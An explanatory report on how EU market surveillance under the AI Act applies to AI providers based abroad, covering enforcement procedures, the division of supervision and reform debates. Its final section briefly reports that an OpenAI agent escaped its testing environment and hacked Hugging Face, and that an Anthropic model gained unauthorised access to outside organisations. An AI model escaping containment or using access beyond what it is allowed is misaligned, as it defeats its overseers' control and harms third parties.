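# Can product-safety market surveillance enforce AI rules on providers outside the EU?

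## How the EU polices products and what the AI Act took over

Market surveillance is the work public authorities do to ensure that products on sale in the European Union, or on their way into it, follow EU rules. Inspectors take toys from shops for laboratory testing, ask manufacturers for test reports and order dangerous goods off the market. Each of the 27 member states has its own market surveillance authorities, which get most of their powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which gave much of the policing of artificial intelligence to authorities of the same kind, with the same powers. The companies they police now include some that have no office in the EU and send no physical products there.

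### From the factory to the shop shelf

The EU writes most of its product laws to a common template, the New Legislative Framework. The law firm Travers Smith describes it as a horizontal framework, in place since 2008, meaning that laws on particular products share its definitions and procedures. Lawmakers set the essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and European standards bodies write standards that supply the technical detail. A standard is harmonised if the European Commission has requested it and then listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers until it can show otherwise.

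The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 applies to a stuffed bear that a factory in China sews for a shop in Lyon. A new regulation will replace the directive from 1 August 2030, according to *EC Publishes Toy Safety Regulation (Reg.(EU) 2025/2509)* (2025), a bulletin from the testing company UL Solutions. The directive limits chemicals in the parts a child can touch, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and has a rule against small parts in toys for children under three. Standards in the EN 71 series turn such requirements into tests and specify details such as how hard a laboratory should pull at the bear's eyes.

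The next step is conformity assessment, the check that the bear meets the requirements. The maker usually does this itself. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant risks and the maker has followed them, it runs or buys the tests, compiles the technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. A notified body (an independent testing organisation approved by a member state) must examine a specimen only if the standards have gaps or the maker has departed from them. The maker then puts the CE marking on the bear. The marking is the maker's own statement that the toy complies, though shoppers often mistake it for official approval.

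The importer in France now places the bear on the market, which in EU law means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for money or free of charge. The importer must check that the maker has met its obligations and print its own name and address on the toy or the packaging. Normally, no public official has looked at the bear by this point.

Authorities check products only after they reach the market, and they check only a sample. An authority may read the paperwork for a teddy bear, buy one and send it to a laboratory. If an eye comes off, the authority writes to the address on the label and demands a remedy. It can order a withdrawal, which stops the supply of bears still in warehouses and shops, or a recall, which brings back those that families have already bought. It warns the other member states through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products.

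This way of working is cheap, and it lets goods move freely between 27 countries. In *A new legislative framework for products* (2025), a resolution passed by 505 votes to 62, the European Parliament credited the framework with making product law more consistent and effective. But because most control comes after the sale, the system depends on there being somebody an inspector can write to, visit and fine. For the bear, the importer fills that role on the factory's behalf. When a family orders the same bear directly from a seller in China, there is no importer, and EU lawmakers have tried to fill the gap by requiring a responsible person in the EU for many such goods.

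The Commission has concluded that the system needs rebuilding. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that groups reviews of the framework, the Market Surveillance Regulation and the rules on standards. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported in September on a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. The AI Act therefore relies on a law that may soon change.

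### What the AI Act copies

*Article 74* of the AI Act, as published in the European Commission's online edition, applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems, mostly through two short clauses. Authorities are to read "product" in that regulation as including AI systems, and "economic operator" as including every operator listed in Article 2(1) of the Act.

Article 2(1) begins with providers, the companies or people that develop an AI system or model, or have it developed, and place it on the market under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up consolidated text, shows that the Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market whether they are based inside or outside the Union. The Act also covers providers and deployers abroad when people use the system's output in the EU. On paper, a recruitment-software company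 in Toronto therefore has the same duties as one in Munich, and the same authorities may give it orders.

The list also includes deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The family that buys the bear has no duties under toy law, but an employer in Lyon that screens applicants with the Canadian software has duties under the AI Act and an address in France. The authority can order the employer to stop using the software even if the provider in Toronto doesn't respond, though it would have to do the same with every other customer it could find.

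The rest of the structure is also similar to that for the bear. The Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools or safety components of regulated products. Their providers must meet essential requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE marking. Here too, providers mostly assess themselves. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that notified bodies currently have a role only in biometrics. The regulation also lets a toymaker skip the notified body for a toy with a high-risk AI component if toy law already allows that and the toymaker has applied harmonised standards or official common specifications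 for all the AI requirements.

The AI Act gives authorities some powers that go further than those for goods. Under Article 74, they can inspect and obtain samples remotely, access the provider's documentation and training data, and, once other tests have failed to settle the matter, access its source code. The authority that checks toys also checks high-risk AI inside them, using toy law's own procedures where they give equivalent protection. The Omnibus moved machinery almost entirely out of the Act and into machinery law. The AI Office, a Commission service, supervises general-purpose AI models and, since July 2026, some of the AI systems built on them.

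### From a suspicion to an EU-wide restriction

Articles 79 to 83 set out what an authority does when it suspects a problem. Four of the five follow, in the same order, the model articles that the EU wrote in 2008 for all product laws; Article 80 is new. Suppose the company in Toronto also sells software that reads employees' emotions from their webcams, and a worker in Spain complains. The Act bans this practice in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. Anyone may complain, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

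Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority must have "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights before it evaluates the system. It checks the system against all of the Act's requirements, pays particular attention to vulnerable groups, and involves the bodies that protect fundamental rights where those rights are at risk. The operators must cooperate. The Act sets no time limit for the evaluation.

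If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to correct it, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days, whereas toy law requires only a "reasonable period". Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, the operator normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order. If the authority believes the problem extends beyond its country, it tells the Commission and the other member states, and the operator must take corrective action on every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the Union.

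If the operator fails to act, the authority takes provisional measures itself by prohibiting or restricting the system on its national market, or by having it withdrawn or recalled. It must notify the Commission and the other states without undue delay. The notice must identify the system, its origin and supply chain, the alleged breach, and the operator's arguments. The other authorities then report any measures of their own, or object.

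If neither an authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply in their markets too. If one of them does object, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the operator and decide within six months of the original notice whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member state must act; otherwise, the first state must lift it. For banned practices such as the emotion reader, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

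Together, these deadlines are fairly short. If the Commission keeps to them, getting from the authority's finding to a duty on all 27 states in a contested case would take about three months for the emotion reader and seven or eight for an ordinary high-risk system. If the provider does not cooperate, however, the procedure ends with orders to national authorities to keep the system off their markets, and the articles do not specify how to do that when the provider runs it from abroad.

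The other three articles deal with special cases. The Commission's *Article 80* covers providers that declare their own system not to be high-risk although it falls within one of the listed areas. The authority can overrule them, demand full compliance, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules. Such providers must register the system in an EU database, which at least gives inspectors a record of it. *Article 82* lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. *Article 83* covers formal breaches, such as a missing CE marking, declaration, registration, technical documentation or authorised representative. The representative is the person or company in the EU that a foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint to deal with the authorities. If the provider does not correct the breach, the authority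 can restrict or withdraw the system without proving that it is dangerous. This is probably the easiest case to make against a foreign provider that ignores the Act altogether.

### What applies, and since when

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved several of them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
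| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement |
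| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys |

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. In the Omnibus, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and late national authorities. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found in summer 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for some AI systems.

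The new ban is narrower than its title suggests. A provider breaks it if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do so and lacks reasonable safeguards, so a general image generator with working filters stays legal.

The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, but the procedure national authorities use to enforce them against a risky system has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Until December 2027, authorities can use it mainly against banned practices and against breaches of the transparency duties that also present a risk. No authority has yet used it against a foreign high-risk system, so the best evidence on how it would work comes from enforcement against goods.

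A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type. A foreign provider that launches its recruitment tool in the EU in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. However, providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

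### Where AI differs from a toy

The bear came through a port in a box with somebody's address on it, but an AI system can reach a user in Lyon through a web page that runs on servers in California, or as a downloaded file. EU lawmakers knew of both routes, since the recitals of the Omnibus mention providers that keep control of a system through a platform or web interface, and also open-source releases. Customs officers have nothing to inspect on either route. When Article 79 obliges an authority to take a system off its national market, there may also be no stock to remove. The authority needs cooperation from the provider or from a company between the provider and the user. Otherwise, it must go to the deployers one by one.

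AI can also change after its release. A toy bear stays as it was when tested, and a laboratory result for one bear holds for the whole batch. The Act's definition of an AI system, which Springlex's *Article 79* prints alongside the article, includes the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Even a system that does not learn in use can change overnight if its provider replaces the model behind the web page. This can help an authority, because a provider that runs its own service, unlike a toymaker, can correct its product for every user in an afternoon, so 15 working days is a realistic deadline for a willing company. A provider cannot correct a file that users have already downloaded in this way.

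It also weakens the evidence, because the system an inspector tested in March may no longer exist in May, and a fix made under pressure can later disappear unnoticed. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but the provider judges first whether a modification is substantial, and an inspector who doubts that judgment has to test the system again.

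## Three answers and the arguments for them

People give three main answers to whether product inspectors can enforce AI rules on foreign providers. Some think they can, because foreign companies want European customers and the authorities control access to them. Others think they can't, because market surveillance already fails against foreign sellers of ordinary goods, and software is harder to find and stop than a toy. A third group thinks it could work if an EU body ran the important cases and the law put more pressure on the companies that bring foreign products to European users. Few writers have asked exactly this question. Most of the arguments come from neighbouring debates, and some of the organisations that make them were discussing only goods.

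### The price of entry

The case for yes begins with what foreign companies want. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the EU exports its rules to the rest of the world without needing treaties or help from other governments. When EU governments approved the AI Act in 2024, they announced that it could set a global standard, a claim that *Brussels effect or experimentalism* traces to Bradford.

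Bradford (2021), in the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for the effect. The market must be so large that companies can't skip it. The state needs institutions able to make and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can leave a strict country. Anyone who sells to those consumers has to follow the local rules. Companies must also find it better to run one version of a product everywhere than to keep a laxer one for other markets. Under these conditions, Bradford argued, the EU doesn't have to coerce anybody, because few global companies can give up its market and they must meet its standards to sell there.

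The last condition explains why EU rules also protect buyers outside the EU, but enforcement inside the EU doesn't depend on it. For the AI Act to work there, it is enough that the provider in Toronto would rather comply than lose its European customers.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the Act while it was still a proposal. From figures for AI spending, software sales and GDP, they concluded that the EU probably accounts for at least 15 per cent of the world AI market, which they thought enough to make companies adapt. They also expected companies to adapt because multinationals dominate the industry, and a large company has more European revenue to cover the fixed cost of compliance and more reputation to lose. They expected the strongest effect among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They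 thought the effect less likely in credit scoring, where markets are regional, and in systems bought by governments, which tend to prefer European developers.

Their main precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. From a 2017 survey, the consultancy PwC estimated that 68 per cent of American companies would spend between $1 million and $10 million to comply, and another 9 per cent would spend more. These were plans made before the law applied, but they suggest that many foreign companies will pay to keep access to the EU market before any regulator has fined them.

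Authorities can use access to the EU market as leverage only if they can withdraw it, and on paper they can. The European Commission lists corrective orders, penalties and proposals for joint investigations with the Commission among their powers. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) severely criticises the Act's enforcement but also describes these powers as wide. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities order intermediaries to stop offering a product, and the paper counts online services that sell access to AI models among those intermediaries.

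The Act's drafters also tried to give authorities a contact within the EU. According to *Recital 82*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a person established in the EU must be able to supply information on a system's compliance "under all circumstances". The recital gives the authorised representative a "pivotal role" in ensuring that high-risk systems comply. Authorities can also draw on existing methods. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that they already rely heavily on the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product rules.

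Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure that authorities would have the staff to find and punish violations, and they called their conclusions tentative. They also noted that firms with few customers might prefer to leave. But the theory has a gap, because it covers only two choices, complying or leaving, and a small web service can do neither. It can stay available in Lyon, take subscriptions from French users and ignore the authority's letters. The theory is strongest for companies with a lot to lose in Europe, and it is little help in predicting what a service like this would do.

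Political will is another weak point. *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam*, from the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, describes governments in Europe and elsewhere turning away from regulation and towards growth, while Washington puts pressure on those it accuses of discrimination. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on the EU scaling back the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He did not include the AI Act, but most of the biggest foreign AI providers are American. By contrast, Bradford (2025) argued in an opinion article that the American retreat from regulation gave Europe a chance to lead on AI rules, which it should not give up out of "appeasement or misplaced fear". Her article is advice to the EU, which suggests that the outcome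 is uncertain.

### What already fails with goods

Sceptics point first to the EU's record on imported parcels. Orgalim's *The European Product Act* (2026) concludes that EU market surveillance is "still not working as it should". Orgalim represents Europe's technology industries, from machinery to electronics, whose members compete with importers that cut corners, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But Hanna Anttilainen, from the staff of the European commissioner responsible for the single market, used nearly the same words at a round table recorded in EFM's *Promoting Competitiveness by Reinforcing the EU's Market Surveillance System* (2025). She also described customs and surveillance authorities as overwhelmed by cheap imports.

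Orgalim sees a lack of resources as one cause. Understaffed authorities concentrate on consumer safety and neglect products sold to businesses, wrongly assuming these are more likely to comply. This matters for AI because many high-risk systems, including recruitment software, are sold to businesses. Another cause is the EU address itself, because inspectors must painstakingly check whether the representative named for an imported product exists, holds a mandate and has given accurate information. Orgalim calls this a "cat and mouse game" and wants the law to provide a way to verify these details.

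Consumer groups also see a gap in the law. *Towards the European Product Act*, published in June 2026 by BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer associations, notes that the duty to name an EU-based operator covers only some categories of goods, and that online marketplaces are not economic operators under product law. When inspectors cannot find the manufacturer, there may be nobody in the EU who is liable.

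The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, takes a milder view. It considers the legal foundation robust and sees the problem as a gap between the rules and what happens in practice. Its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* still calls for minimum quality criteria for authorised representatives, on whom Recital 82 depends.

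None of these organisations has said that market surveillance will fail for AI. Orgalim mentions the AI Act only as one of several new laws that will add to the authorities' work, and BEUC's paper is about consumer goods. The Committee comes closest by recommending that a revised regulation address the specific characteristics of AI and other digital technologies, but it doesn't specify those characteristics in its key points. The sceptics are therefore making their own inference from goods to AI, and whether it holds depends on why the system fails for goods. The problem carries over if the cause is that foreign sellers have nobody in the EU who must answer for them, but the record on goods may be a poor guide if the cause is the number of parcels, since one AI provider can serve millions of people.

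### The quarrel with the product model

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius went further than the trade bodies, arguing that product safety law was the wrong tool for much of what the Act tries to do, wherever the provider is based. They described the 2021 draft as "stitched together" from 1980s product regulation and several other bodies of law.

Their first objection is to self-assessment. Product law justifies it on the grounds that manufacturers know their own designs, whereas a public agency assesses a medicine before anyone may sell it. The draft Act followed the model for goods, so standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules and providers would "quietly self-assess against" them.

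They also thought the job was too large and unfamiliar for the authorities. Earlier laws of this type had never placed duties on people who simply use a product. Under the draft Act, inspectors would have to look for synthetic content on social networks, judge manipulative digital practices and examine the software that runs welfare systems. The two authors doubted that the authorities had the power to identify professional users who communicate through an AI system on somebody else's platform, or the forensic skill to investigate them. The Commission estimated that the whole task would require between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, which the two authors called "dangerously optimistic".

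Another part of the critique is that authorities would struggle to get information about foreign providers. Under the draft, their main source was a chain of notifications, in which users report new risks to the provider and the provider reports them to the authority. A provider abroad that ignores the Act won't pass these reports on. The public database of high-risk systems was meant to help authorities find illicit AI, but providers enter their own systems in it, so those who want to stay hidden don't register.

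Complaints could fill the gap, but the draft gave people affected by a system no right to make one. They also could not challenge an authority that did nothing, because only those with duties under the Act could contest the authority's decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this a serious loss. In data protection, complaints had produced important court rulings when regulators were reluctant to confront powerful technology companies. Enforcement was slow even there, and the two writers expected it to be worse under the AI Act.

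The lawmakers answered part of this before they adopted the Act. Anyone may now complain, and the Commission calls complaints an essential contribution to enforcement. It also expects the authorities to be independent and impartial, which the draft had not guaranteed. But the improvement is limited. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority must handle a complaint competently but may weigh it like any other information, so it can file a complaint against a service on another continent and do nothing more. Their points about staff and expertise don't depend on the draft's wording.

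*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether a system that satisfies the Act's technical requirements will actually protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If it doesn't, a foreign provider could comply fully and still put Europeans at risk. This objection is to the Act's content, and it would apply equally to providers inside the EU.

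### A stronger centre and the companies in between

Many critics want to rebuild the present system by giving cross-border cases to a European body and placing more responsibility on the businesses through which foreign products reach European users.

The EU centralised enforcement further in 2026, when the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over more AI systems. In the recitals, the EU justified the change by the need for coherence and effectiveness and by the systems' reach and impact. The Commission was already the only supervisor of general-purpose models, so when one corporate group makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, a single supervisor can now examine both. A similar argument applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. The recitals add that these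 services can cause complex and large harms to society.

These reasons do not depend on where a provider is established, although many of the companies that fit the description are foreign. The recitals also state that legal competence alone is not enough. They say the Commission should give the AI Office adequate funding and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave the amount of funding to the budget procedure.

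In the debate on goods, several participants have called for a stronger EU role in enforcement. BEUC wants the EU to be able to inspect, request corrective action and impose penalties in cross-border cases of common interest, and to audit member states that persistently fail to enforce the rules. It argues that dialogue with traders is not enough without a deterrent. The European Economic and Social Committee wants a European enforcement capacity for systemic cross-border risks and large-scale digital trade. At the EFM round table, Anttilainen suggested that a new EU authority might step in where national enforcement falls seriously short, and a Siemens representative supported such a body as a way to pool scarce resources. Orgalim also supports one, provided it complements the national authorities, which would still do most of the work.

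Authorities can usually reach the marketplace even when they can't reach the foreign seller. BEUC wants marketplaces to become economic operators, liable when no manufacturer, importer or representative exists in the EU, when nobody can find one, or when the one they find does too little. Authorities can already order a marketplace to remove a product after an inspector has found a breach, but liability would give the marketplace a reason to look for breaches itself. The Committee's version borrows from the Digital Services Act and would add responsibilities for companies whose size creates systemic compliance risks.

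For AI, the nearest equivalents of a marketplace are app stores, hosting companies and online model repositories. BEUC and the Committee don't make this comparison in their proposals, and it is imperfect, since a provider that runs its service from its own website may need none of them. The two parts of the programme, a central authority and duties on intermediaries, could also be adopted separately. A central authority with no power over intermediaries would have more legal resources than a national one, but the same trouble with a provider that doesn't respond. A strong duty on app stores could help even if 27 national authorities went on enforcing it.

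Defenders of national competence argue that national authorities should keep responsibility for enforcement. The Omnibus recitals accept this in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor. A bank supervisor, for example, knows how banks use credit models and already has the right to request information about them. Governments accepted central supervision of AI with large exceptions. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive competence include AI covered by product legislation, certain listed high-risk systems, and AI used in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the justice system.

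*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the practical argument that EU-wide enforcement still needs national authorities, for example when it involves coercive measures on a member state's territory. Some in industry doubt that new bodies or rules are needed. At the EFM round table, the steel-wire manufacturer Bekaert argued that the Market Surveillance Regulation could stay as it is if all member states used its tools, and used them in the same way.

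The weakness of the national case is that some of the authorities it relies on were late. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' remarks on the Omnibus, Ireland asked for further consideration of a German suggestion to move back the deadline for settling national supervisory structures, or to have the Commission wait before starting infringement proceedings against states that had missed it. A government can reasonably ask for more time, but the delay can still leave a foreign provider with no supervisor.

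### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Who is competent? If the AI Office supervises most of the foreign services that Europeans use, the shortage of inspectors in the member states matters less. If the listed high-risk uses stay largely national, it matters a great deal.
- Does anyone in the EU answer for the provider? The optimists rely on the authorised representative, while Orgalim's members have seen what a name on a label can be worth. A representative who can produce documents is useful, but one who can also get the system changed is worth far more.
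- Do authorities find the breaches? Losing the European market frightens only a company that expects somebody to notice.
- Can they stop the supply? Customs can hold a robot with AI inside, but not a web page, so for most services this depends on whether an intermediary exists and whether the law can make it act.
- Do penalties bite? A company with European subsidiaries and customers has something to lose. For one with neither, a fine may be only a letter, and much depends on whether anyone abroad would help to collect it.

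## Which foreign AI national authorities are responsible for

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, separately from the AI systems that companies build on it. The Commission supervises every general-purpose model on the EU market. Its AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities share responsibility for the systems. Which of them handles a case usually depends on who made the underlying model, and never on the provider's country.

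### Who supervises what

Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers, which it does through the AI Office. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a serious risk. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. If these don't settle whether the provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives the provider the same procedural rights as a manufacturer under the Market Surveillance Regulation.

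These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Articles 91 to 93 are addressed to the model's provider and do not authorise orders to app stores or hosting companies, although the Market Surveillance Regulation authorises such orders for goods and AI systems. If a foreign developer ignores the Commission, the Commission or a national authority would therefore have to act against the systems built on the model.

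Article 75, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, divides up the systems. In the amended text, as the European Commission's *Article 75* gives it, a system goes to the AI Office if it runs on a general-purpose model and the same provider, or two companies in the same corporate group, developed both. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these under the Digital Services Act once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Everything else stays national, as do four exceptions to the same-provider rule:

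- AI related to products under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as toys and medical devices
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and road traffic
- AI that law enforcement authorities, border management authorities or financial institutions provide
- AI for the administration of justice

The exception for police, border guards and banks covers only systems "provided by" these bodies. It matters only if the same organisation or group also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which few police forces will do. On this wording, a foreign developer that sells a police force a tool built on the developer's own model probably answers to the AI Office. The exceptions for infrastructure and justice depend on what the system is for, so they also cover foreign suppliers.

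The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A national authority that cannot supervise a foreign chatbot therefore still supervises the local employers and hospitals that use it.

### Six cases

In each of these cases the Commission supervises the general-purpose model. The table shows who supervises the system.

| Case | Supervisor of the system | Reason |
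|---|---|---|
| A US developer's own chatbot | AI Office | One company made the model and the chatbot |
| A Chinese developer's own chatbot | AI Office | The same rule applies |
| A US recruitment tool built on another firm's model | National authorities | The two providers are unrelated |
| A Chinese toy with a chatbot inside | National toy authorities | Toy law is listed in Annex I |
| An assistant built into a very large platform | AI Office | The platform's designation decides, whoever made the model |
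| An open-weight model that a Spanish firm downloads and runs | Spanish authority | The firm built a system on somebody else's model |

OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT even without the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the service's risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

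Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They regard the status of the chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web, as open. That question makes little difference for ChatGPT under the AI Act, because the same-provider rule already covers it. It would matter for a popular chatbot running on another firm's model, since only a designation could move that chatbot from the national authorities to the AI Office.

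A Chinese developer's chatbot falls under the AI Office for the same reason as an American one, provided the developer offers it in the EU. In practice the two cases may differ greatly, because OpenAI has an Irish company that files its reports under the Digital Services Act, while a smaller developer in China may have nobody in the EU.

The recruitment tool stays with the national authorities because its maker rents the model from another company. The Toronto company's software does too if it runs on someone else's model. Article 75 names no lead authority for such a provider, so any member state where the tool is on sale could start a case, and none is required to act first. National authorities also supervise a tool that runs on a narrow model, such as one trained only to rank CVs, even if one company made both the tool and the model. But if the developer of a general-purpose model buys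 the recruitment firm, supervision passes to the AI Office because the two companies belong to one group, even if the software has not changed.

The Annex I exception applies to the toy even if the Chinese manufacturer trained the model itself. If the manufacturer also offers the chatbot as a phone app, the AI Office would presumably supervise the app while toy inspectors handle the toy.

These exceptions apply only to the same-provider rule, so they don't cover an assistant on a very large platform. Under the Omnibus recitals, examination of the assistant starts with the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

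The Spanish firm is the easiest to reach. It has an address in Spain, and if it builds a tool for its own staff on a downloaded model, it is normally both the provider and the deployer of that tool. The model's foreign developer answers only to the Commission. Even if the Commission had the model withdrawn, the firm's copy would keep working.

### How the two levels work together

A national authority cannot open its own case against a provider under the AI Office's supervision, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the provider, describes the facts and identifies the provisions at issue. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it won't.

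That is slow for urgent cases. If the maker of the emotion-reading software had also built the model, a national authority could wait four months just to learn whether the AI Office would take the case. The whole ordinary procedure for a banned practice should take less time than that. Meanwhile, the authority could act against local employers that use the software, but not against the provider.

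Requests to the AI Office also have to go through a national single point of contact, and in summer 2026 most EU countries did not yet have this official route. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had definitively notified a contact point, while notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still depended on final national decisions.

Another link lets national authorities get help from the AI Office with systems they supervise themselves. Suppose a French inspector examines the Toronto recruitment tool and needs to know how the underlying model was trained. The Toronto company may not know, because another firm built the model. If the French authority has made "all appropriate efforts" and still can't finish the investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This is probably the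 most useful of the links for supervising foreign providers, because a small authority can benefit from the Commission's legal power over a large developer. It works only if the AI Office already has the information or can get it from the developer in time.

The AI Office must notify the national authority before banning, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system on that authority's market, but the authority cannot veto the measure. The AI Office also copies its requests for information to the authority in the state where the company or its legal representative is situated. For a foreign provider with neither an office nor a representative in the EU, there is no such state.

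### What the AI Office has done since August

Before its powers began, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with model providers, and the European Commission said that these would remain its "first tool of choice" afterwards. Many of the largest foreign developers had already signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

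The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known how many were foreign or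 whether any were Chinese.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Only a request by formal decision compels a reply. For models, Euractiv writes that companies are legally bound to answer, but that in practice a company that stays silent gets another request before it risks a fine.

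The most public dispute involves two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the office asked for more in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

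It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question for models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. One likely difficulty is that product-law duties generally begin when a product reaches the market, and a model in a laboratory may not have got there. But the rules for models are not purely product rules. The European Commission notes that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release.

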